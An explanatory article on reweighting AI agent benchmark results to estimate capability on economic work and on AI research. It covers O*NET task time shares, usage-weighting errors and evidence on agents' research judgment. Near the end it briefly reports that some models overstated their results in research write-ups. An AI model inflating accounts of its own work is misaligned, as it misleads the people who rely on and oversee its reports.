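# Reweighting AI agent benchmark results to estimate capability on a different mix of tasks

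## What an agent benchmark average measures

An AI agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt a success or a failure. Developers and outside testers run AI agents on these tasks and publish the share that each agent completes. Readers usually want to use this figure to judge how much the agent could do in some other setting, such as an office or the research department of a company that builds AI. Benchmarks represent the work in both places poorly, because they contain a lot of programming and other tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

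Pollsters have the same problem when the people who answer the phone differ from the people who vote. They usually correct for it by reweighting, which means computing the result separately for each kind of respondent and then averaging those results, weighting each kind by its share of the electorate. One can treat benchmark tasks like respondents and average an agent's results across kinds of task, weighting each kind by its share of the work one cares about.

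### Agents, tasks and time horizons

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools (such as a command line or a web browser) and returns the result of each action. The model reads the result, chooses its next action, and repeats this until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. A score measures the model and scaffold together, since the same model can do better or worse in another scaffold.

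*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical collection of tasks, assembled at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. Most of the tasks consist of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a scoring program. One task, which takes a person about nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, because an agent that passes once may fail the next time. The success rate on a task is the share of runs that pass, and the benchmark average is the mean of those rates over the tasks.

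Even that mean doesn't have to count all tasks equally. Some of METR's tasks are very similar, such as a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one, so Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a large family less weight. They did this for variety, and the weights don't reflect how often people do such work for a living.

METR condenses the results into a time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of these measurements, the procedure starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve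 as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and α and β are two numbers fitted for each agent. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks and has no bearing on how long an agent can run unattended.

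An agent's time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian formally define it, depends on the task mix as well as the agent. For a distribution of tasks D, they define p(t) as the agent's average success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and the horizon as the length at which p(t) equals one half. This definition holds only task length constant, so replacing D with another distribution changes the horizon unless the new tasks of each length are, on average, as hard for the agent as the old ones.

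METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is therefore largely an average over tasks it can do and tasks it cannot. A law office's two-hour tasks might fall mostly into either group.

### How the mix moves the average

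For example, suppose a benchmark has two strata, which are groups of tasks that share recorded features. One stratum consists of programming tasks graded by a test program, and the other consists of writing and planning tasks graded by an expert.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on programming tasks | 80% | 65% |
| Success on writing and planning tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Average if 90% of tasks are programming | 75% | 63.5% |
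| Average if 30% of tasks are programming | 45% | 54.5% |

Each average is the sum of the agent's success rates in the strata, each multiplied by that stratum's share of the tasks. For agent A under the first mix, that is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. A leads by 11.5 points under the first mix and B leads by 9.5 under the second, although neither agent has changed. Their averages are equal when programming makes up four sevenths of the tasks, about 57%. The reversal is possible only because each agent leads in one stratum. An agent that leads in both stays ahead under every mix, but its average still varies with the mix, between its lowest and highest stratum success rates.

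Real agents show gaps at least as wide as these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports measurements of coding agents at work in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An average over only the training-run checks and the inference tasks could lie anywhere between 25% and 79%, depending on how many of each it included.

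The mix can also change unintentionally. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the leading horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

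Some of these shifts are noise, since the new figures mostly lie within the old margins of error. METR had also changed its testing software, but it traced only a small share of the shifts to that change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it concluded that testers need to define the distribution of tasks over which they want to measure performance.

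### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark average is an estimate of an agent's success on the source distribution, which is the mix of benchmark tasks the agent was tested on. The target distribution is the mix of tasks one wants to draw a conclusion about, such as the work of an AI laboratory or all the paid work in a country.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how much agent benchmarks differ from general economic work. They gathered 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. A benchmark qualified if the agent acts step by step in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work activities. They compared the benchmarks against O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks and activities that make up each one.

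Wang and colleagues built two classification trees from O\*NET. One divides 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, into occupations and then into concrete tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other sorts work from all occupations into 41 kinds of activity, which they call skills. Official US statistics on employment and pay use the same occupation codes as O\*NET, so they could assign a number of workers and total wages to each branch.

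Wang and colleagues then reduced the 72,342 tasks to 10,288 by sampling the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added little that was new. GPT-5, a language model, read each of the remaining tasks and assigned it to every branch that fitted it. It found a valid place among the job domains for 91.2% of them.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked some of the assignments. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% for job domains and 89.3% for skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Either way, roughly one assignment in ten is open to dispute, mainly where the task description is vague. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

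Computer and mathematical occupations employ 7.6% of US workers by Wang and colleagues' count, but their tasks dominate the benchmarks. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering work, and 70% of legal work as digital, so these shares are not small because the work is physical. Benchmark tasks are also concentrated in two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by the activity's importance in it. Very few tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

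These shares are less precise than their decimals suggest. They are based on 19,179 mapped examples, more than the 10,288 sampled tasks, presumably because one task can count in several domains. The sampling also reduced the differences in size between benchmarks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop hold about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks but only about a seventh of the sample, so counting every task would have given different percentages. And the 7.6% is a share of all employment, including physical labour, so computing's share of computer-based work must be larger. Correcting for these problems is unlikely to close gaps as wide as those in management and law, but the problems do make the paper's percentages unsuitable for direct use as weights.

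No single benchmark has this pooled mix, either. GDPval, a set of 220 economically valuable tasks, covers 47.8% of the domain tree. SWE-bench, a set of software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, covers 13.0%. Reweighting a score therefore requires the source distribution of the benchmark that produced it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders favouring convenient domains, where they can state tasks in plain instructions and verify results easily. They infer this from the pattern and do not test it separately, but METR's practice fits the explanation. Kwa and colleagues scored every task automatically and designed the tasks to need little of the background knowledge an employee picks up on the job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) likewise argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

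If they are right, the selection happens within each domain as well as between domains. The legal tasks in a benchmark will tend to be those with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, so an average with the correct shares of law, management and programming could still be too high.

### Why the gap matters for risk

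Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have committed to basing safety measures on what their systems can do. The thresholds in their safety frameworks concern matters such as how much of AI research an AI could take over, or what it could do in a cyberattack. A government worried about employment is concerned with the whole economy. A benchmark average is not a direct measure of any of these. Testers have begun to study such questions directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of research inside one company, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations chosen for their relevance to the same question.

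The error from treating a benchmark average as an estimate of capability on a different mix of tasks may be very large. Naam compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with horizons he took from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't isolate the effect of task mix, because the benchmark-based horizons were converted from a composite index, and critics have objected that the internal data may include tasks that no agent could complete.

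A benchmark average can also understate how useful agents would be, for example if hard inference code dominated the average but a laboratory's staff spent most of their hours checking training runs. Time horizons differ between domains by large factors, and developers train their agents on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so a correction has to start from the particular target mix of tasks.

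Survey statistics and causal inference might supply that correction. Poststratification, a survey method, averages the results for each group of tasks, weighted by the group's share of the target mix. The theory of transportability, from causal inference, gives the conditions under which a result from one population holds in another. The first step is to define the target and measure its mix of tasks, both for the economy at large and for AI research. The next steps are to set out the assumptions under which a benchmark success rate applies to the target, choose the task features, calculate the estimate and look for errors. Developers' training choices are one source of error, and the failures of the same methods in elections, health surveys, programme evaluation and machine learning point to others. The estimate must still be checked against a small random sample of real target tasks.

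## Measuring the task mix of general economic work

Reweighting a benchmark score to reflect general economic work requires a table of the share of all work in each stratum. No statistical agency publishes one, and "all work" is ambiguous, so two careful analysts could build quite different tables. An analyst therefore has to define the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, before looking for data.

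### Choosing what to count

Every candidate is a weighted average of success rates, as in the example of agents A and B:

θ = Σ Wₛ pₛ

Here pₛ is the agent's success rate in stratum s, and Wₛ is that stratum's share of the target. The analyst has to decide whether physical work counts, whether to weight by number of tasks, workers, pay or time, and whether the target is work as people do it now or only the part they delegate to AI.

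Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours. Twenty are analysts earning $60 an hour and 80 are care aides earning $20. Each job has two tasks.

| Task | Share of the worker's time | Agent's success rate | Share of that time people hand to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: analysing data | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Analyst: negotiating with clients by email | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Aide: typing up visit notes | 10% | 90% | 75% |
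| Aide: washing and lifting patients | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The same four success rates then give six different answers.

| Weighting | Agent's average success |
|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 42.5% |
| Each worker counts equally, and each task equally within a job | 44.0% |
| Working time | 16.4% |
| Pay for working time | 24.9% |
| Working time on computer tasks only | 58.6% |
| Working time that people hand to AI | 75.6% |

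The estimate falls so far when tasks are weighted by time instead of count because visit notes are a quarter of the listed tasks but only 8% of working time. Restricting the target to computer tasks removes only work at which the agent fails, so its 16.4 points are divided by 0.28, the share of working time spent on computer tasks. The right figure depends on the question. Estimating how many hours of labour agents could take over requires weighting by time, while estimating the value of that labour requires weighting by pay.

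Pay weights require the extra assumption that every hour of work in an occupation is paid the same, because official US statistics report pay by occupation, not by task. An hour a lawyer spends filing therefore counts as much as an hour in court.

What counts as "computer work" also depends heavily on the rule used. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started from the 18,796 task statements in the O\*NET database and kept tasks that people can finish on a computer and do more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers. The language model GPT-4o judged the computer criteria. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, whereas Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 computer-based tasks in 743 occupations. The narrower rule would exclude the care aide's notes, because most of the aide's job isn't done on a computer. It also excludes the yearly budget, however many days that takes,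 because the task isn't done often enough.

### From task lists to working time

O\*NET doesn't record how much time workers spend on each task, so most studies of AI and jobs have used the data it does record. Its surveyors ask workers whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a scale of one to five, and how often they do it. A task is "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least three, and "supplemental" otherwise. *Working with AI* (2025) gives each task a weight of 2 to the power of its importance, multiplied by the share of workers who call it relevant, so one extra point of importance doubles the weight. Importance is a doubtful proxy for time. Barbers, for example, rate both sterilising instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they spend far longer cutting hair.

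That example comes from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which estimates time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. It calculates the daily time on a task by multiplying how many times a worker does it per day by how long it takes each time.

They convert O\*NET's seven answer categories for task frequency into instances per day. "Hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" 2 and "daily" 1. Rarer categories become fractions that depend on the hours and weeks worked in the occupation, taken from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey. A worker who says the task isn't relevant counts as zero. Averaged over respondents, for example, dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and run community health clinics 0.001 times a day.

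No public dataset records how long it takes to do a task once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a language model for these times, but the answers, multiplied by the task frequencies, added up to more time than people work. They therefore asked the model, GPT-5.2, the easier question of which task takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks within an occupation. They discarded ties, "can't tell" answers, and answers to which the model assigned a probability below 70%. They then ranked the tasks from the remaining answers using Copeland's method, a voting rule based on pairwise contests.

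A linear program then converts the ranking into hours. Linear programming finds the values that make some quantity as large as possible while satisfying a set of linear constraints. For each occupation, with fₜ as the daily frequency of task t and wₜ as the unknown length of one instance, the program is:

maximise w(longest) − w(shortest)

subject to Σ wₜ fₜ = 7 hours; wᵢ ≥ wⱼ + ε if task i ranks just above task j; and wₜ ≥ 0

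The budget is seven hours rather than eight to leave room for breaks and activities that O\*NET doesn't list. The constant ε is the minimum gap between neighbouring tasks. A task's time share is wₜ fₜ / 7.

A ranking alone doesn't determine these lengths. Suppose a job has three tasks, ordered from shortest to longest, that a worker does four times, twice and once a day, and let ε be one hour. The program sets the lengths to 0, 1 and 5 hours, so the tasks take up 0, 2 and 5 hours of the day. Maximizing the smallest time share under the same constraints instead gives lengths of about 26, 86 and 146 minutes, so the tasks take up 1.7, 2.9 and 2.4 hours.

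The choice of objective mattered less in the real data. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the alternative objective, their conclusions hardly changed. For each occupation, they also searched for the solution that met the constraints but was furthest from their own. The distance, computed as the square root of the summed squared differences in daily hours, averaged 1.5 hours and reached 6 in the worst case. In 64% of occupations, the constraints could not all be met, because a long list of tasks, each at least ε longer than the next, can exceed a seven-hour day. The researchers then dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed. Part of the precision therefore comes from ε, which the researchers chose without data from workers.

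### How far to trust the time shares

To check the rankings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 86 human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. They removed people who failed comprehension or consistency checks, which left 52 workers, 10 or 11 in each occupation. Each worker compared pairs of tasks and could then edit the resulting ranking. Agreement between the program's ranking and the workers' combined ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. A τ of 0.50 means that about three quarters of pairs are in the same order. Individual workers' average agreement with the combined ranking was similar, at 0.46 to 0.67.

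This is decent evidence about which tasks take longer, at least in office jobs. It is weaker evidence about time shares, because nobody recorded how many hours these workers spent on any task. The frequencies were only spot-checked, and one of the checked values, 5.26 instances a day of "continuous instrument monitoring" by airline pilots, suggests that some work doesn't divide into instances. The method also assumes that workers who do a task more often take as long over each instance as other workers do. If they are faster, the method overstates the time spent on the task.

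The time shares have a rank correlation of 0.55 with earlier ones that Tamkin and McCrory obtained by asking a language model directly, but the two sets aren't independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70% cut-off partly because it brought their results closer to Tamkin and McCrory's.

Weighting tasks by even rough estimates of the time they take can greatly change how exposed an occupation appears to be to language models. In a widely reported measure, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could substantially cut the time it takes. They gave core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5. With those weights, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatment, keeping records and referring clients. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take 16% of working time. For forest and conservation workers,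 the highly exposed share falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time. For actuaries, it rises from 37% to 89% because a few long analytical tasks fill most of the day.

Eleven of the 25 occupations most exposed under the old weights drop off the list under the new ones. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, such as travel agents and bookkeepers. The occupations added to the list include economists, statisticians and judicial law clerks. Both lists use the same judgments about individual tasks.

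*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that weighting matters much less, with occupation scores that barely change between equal, importance-based and frequency-based weights. The two findings are compatible because none of those weights measures time. O\*NET frequency alone is an especially misleading proxy for time. Its rank correlation with the estimated time shares is significant in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those is negative, presumably because people do short tasks often. Importance multiplied by frequency, for core tasks only, would be a reasonable low-effort substitute for the time estimates. Its correlation with them is significant in 575 occupations, with an average τ of 0.61 among those.

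Changing the weights also tends to affect comparisons between occupations less than absolute levels, so *Working with AI* treats relative statements about occupations as more reliable. An estimate of how much of the economy's work an agent can do is an absolute level, so it doesn't have that stability.

To estimate the task mix of the whole economy, one multiplies each time share by the number of workers in the occupation and their average hours, then divides by the total across all occupations. Employment estimates differ, however. Anthropic puts computer and mathematical occupations at 4% of US employment, while Wang and colleagues counted 7.6%. Double counting may explain some of the gap. O\*NET splits some official occupations into several of its own (web administrators and information security engineers share one official code), and if each is assigned the official occupation's entire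 workforce, computing's share of employment is overstated.

### What O\*NET leaves out

A sampling frame is a list of the population from which one can draw a sample. O\*NET lists kinds of work, so one cannot draw an actual piece of work from it. Its data are also sparse and partly old. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) reports that O\*NET's surveys average 71 observations per occupation and that the data for some occupations date from 2006.

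The most serious gap for reweighting agent results is in the data on task length. An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so an analyst needs the whole distribution of lengths within each kind of work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give only one length per task statement. Suppose an agent's odds of success on a task of t minutes are 60 to t, which is METR's curve with a time horizon of one hour and β of about 0.69. The agent then succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. Now suppose that half of the instances of some task take 20 minutes and the other half take 100, averaging an hour. The agent succeeds on 75% of the short ones and 37.5% of the long ones. Its successes make up 56% of instances but only 44% of working time, because the long instances take up five sixths of that time.

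Records of AI use might eventually fill this gap. Anthropic reports an early finding by METR that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlate with times measured for software developers. But records of AI use cover only the work that people bring to an AI.

O\*NET task statements also leave out context. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) warns that workers in the same role may picture different situations when they read a statement such as "Formulating basic layout designs". According to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), a language model given only the statement may invent the difficulty, tools and setting. Benchmark builders also have to invent these details, and they end up with very different tasks. One GDPval task for reporters is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources, while one in *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues,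 2026) requires the agent to reconcile several years of water-quality data before it writes anything. Weighting by occupation would treat the two tasks as interchangeable.

Task statements also omit the standard an employer applies to the result. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" could mean a draft that a colleague will check or a final entry that goes to auditors, and an agent might do one acceptably but not the other. Estimating the share of work "completed acceptably" therefore requires a definition of acceptable from another source.

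Finally, the task list goes out of date as work changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the week, so employees have turned to monitoring the output and building tools to see what agents are doing, which the paper calls "meta-work". Anthropic is not a typical employer, but where work changes like this, weights based on older surveys omit the new tasks and overstate the ones that agents have taken over. The analyst also has to decide whether "working time" includes the agents' hours.

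Job advertisements are more current. Meisenbacher and colleagues extracted O\*NET tasks, skills and other features from more than 155 million advertisements and compiled monthly figures for 2015 to 2025. Advertisements can show that employers have begun asking for a task, but they are written to attract applicants, so they are a poor guide to how much time workers spend on that task.

### Work that people delegate to AI

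An analyst might prefer to count only the work that people give to AI, or would like to. Li and colleagues based JobBench on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like to hand over each of their duties. They kept occupations with an average rating above three out of five, ranked those by total wages, and wrote 130 tasks for 35 of them. They also required that each duty be possible to evaluate, and kept a task only if trial runs by various agents had together met more than 90% of its grading criteria. JobBench therefore mostly leaves out work that no agent can yet do, even if workers badly want to delegate it.

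Records of actual use are far larger. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, classifies what people do with Claude. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up roughly 30% of use, more than seven times those occupations' share of US employment. Management tasks made up 4% of sessions, while management occupations account for 7% of employment. Managers were 23% of the users who answered an accompanying survey, so they seem to use Claude mostly for work other than management.

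Using these shares as economic weights would be a mistake, and the size of the error has a simple formula. Let aₛ be the share of working time in stratum s that people hand to AI. Then the average success rate weighted by use is

p̄ + Cov(p, a) / ā

where p̄ is the average success rate over all working time, ā is the average share handed over, and Cov(p, a) is the covariance between success and handing over, also weighted by working time. If people hand over more of the work that agents do well, the second term is positive. In the economy of analysts and aides it adds 59 points to a true figure of 16.4%.

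Scientists' use of AI suggests that the covariance is positive. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), its main finding is that scientists use AI most where the model already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time.

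The measured mix also depends on whose records are used. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used OpenAI's ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The mix also differs between products from the same company. The Decoder reports that business operations and writing make up about half of the use of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and that software development is only a small part.

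Sessions also differ in how much work they represent. According to Anthropic's June report, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. About 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations are personal, as are nearly half of those at weekends, so an analyst would have to remove them to measure work. Use is also concentrated in certain tasks. In a report published in January, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of those conversations.

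AI may be able to do tasks that are absent from the records. Respondents to Anthropic's survey said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic observes people in their occupations doing with Claude. Anthropic suggests the gap exists partly because not everyone in an occupation does every task, and partly because the survey reached heavier users.

Usage weights suit a narrower question, such as how often an agent will fail on the requests its customers currently send. That failure rate can change even when the agent stays the same, because the customers change. For example, Anthropic's newest users bring Claude tasks from lower-paid work than its early, highly technical users did.

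## Measuring the task mix of AI research and development

An analyst can use O\*NET, a government list of tasks, as a starting point for measuring the task mix of the whole economy, but it is less useful for AI research. The closest occupation it lists is "computer and information research scientists", which covers all of computing. The task statements for that occupation are too broad to separate writing the code for an experiment from deciding whether the experiment is worth running.

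Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has therefore proposed an "O\*NET for AI R&D", a shared list of the tasks that make up AI research. Laboratories could ask their staff how much AI speeds up each task, or sort records of internal AI use under headings such as "deciding what experiment to run next". The list would define the strata, but someone would still have to find out how many hours each one takes, which no laboratory has published.

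### What laboratories have disclosed

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed a small group of AI researchers about their work and how soon AI might automate it. The researchers described a cycle of planning, coding, running experiments and analysing them, and tended to expect AI to take over coding and debugging first. Interviews like these can help identify the parts of the job, but they can't measure how a whole laboratory divides its time among them. These interviews also took place before the arrival of coding agents that have since changed how that time is divided.

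Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff on a larger scale. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews and analysed records of how staff used Claude Code. The records cover only work that staff gave to AI, so using them as weights would introduce the same error as weighting tasks in the wider economy by AI usage data.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closest to a published division of the work. It splits building a leading model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. It gives no hours for either, but it describes a situation in which people spend most of their time setting direction even though that is a single-digit percentage of the work, which is possible if agents do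 nearly everything else. An analyst therefore needs each task's share of all the work to estimate how much of a laboratory's work agents can do, but its share of staff hours to estimate how many of those hours agents could save.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed three public measures of AI development: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work by the first measure. That total doesn't show how Claude's share varies between kinds of work. If engineering were half of the work, Claude could be leading 52% of engineering and nothing else, or 26% of every kind of work.

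METR has seen far more information than the public has. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

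Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also gives no acceleration figures for individual stages of model training, which are close to what reweighting would need. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on what *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

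Data on other scientists are a poor substitute for data on AI researchers. Anthropic's estimate of the time researchers spend on data analysis describes science in general, and a biologist's week has little in common with that of someone who trains language models. The time spent on an activity is also a poor measure of its importance. EconoTimes reports that the scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results than data analysis.

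### Four usable strata

Until someone publishes a better list, four strata would capture most of the known differences in how well agents do.

| Stratum | Typical work | What marks it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging training code, building infrastructure | Someone has already said what the code must do |
| Running experiments | Launching and watching runs, adjusting settings to improve a score | The question and the measure of success are fixed |
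| Choosing and interpreting experiments | Picking questions, designing tests, judging whether a result is real | The worker has to decide what would count as progress |
| Coordination | Meetings, sharing out computing power, hiring, reviewing what colleagues and agents produce | The worker is dealing with other people's or agents' work |

Anthropic's split into engineering and research has no obvious place for coordination, which may be growing. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that the company's staff are spending more time in meetings. Reviewing agents' code could reasonably count as either coordination or engineering. The choice affects the result because agents write most of the code and people spend more time checking it, so whichever stratum includes review will grow.

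A laboratory could measure the four shares with a simple staff survey. It could ask 100 staff members, at 50 random moments each, which kind of work they are doing. If coordination takes 10% of their time, 5,000 independent answers would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and a correlation of 0.2 between them would raise the standard error to 1.4 points, which is still precise enough to be useful. The survey would also record the date, which matters because the shares are changing.

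### What agents can do in each stratum

Agents are strong at engineering, though reported figures vary widely. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. It also reports that 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded on the most open-ended tasks staff assigned, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, and engineers chose which tasks to hand over. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. The two companies used different tasks and success criteria, so neither success rate applies to engineering in general.

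Agents probably compare best with people at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

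Anthropic also gave agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents on the share of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

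The evidence on choosing and interpreting experiments conflicts. Five tests bear on it, and they differ in what they left to the agent:

- Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared it with 24 experts they had recruited.
- Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done.
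- Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.
- Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work and had the original authors judge the results.
- METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the outcome from MIT Technology Review.

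| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task |
| Anthropic | Best model's next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results |
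| METR, reported by Newsroom America | METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |

Anthropic's 64% is the easiest of these to discount, because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher was known to have gone wrong. As Anthropic points out, a score above 50% on those moments doesn't mean the model has better judgment than the researcher overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

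The *TasteVal* result is harder to dismiss. Agents may be better than experts at choosing the next experiment within an already defined problem, but still be poor at inventing a method or deciding what is worth measuring. Newer models don't obviously explain the difference. The July result from Kirgis and colleagues could be out of date, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Epoch AI published in the same month as *TasteVal*, and METR published a month later. Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method. The models that didn't know of it also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is itself a failure of interpretation.

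An analyst should therefore split this stratum into choices made within a defined problem and choices of the problem or method. Otherwise the stratum's success rate will depend on which kind of test is more common.

METR's update of 20 November gives similar evidence. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, but agents did worse where feedback takes substantial resources to get or the task needs judgment. In one of the judgment tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

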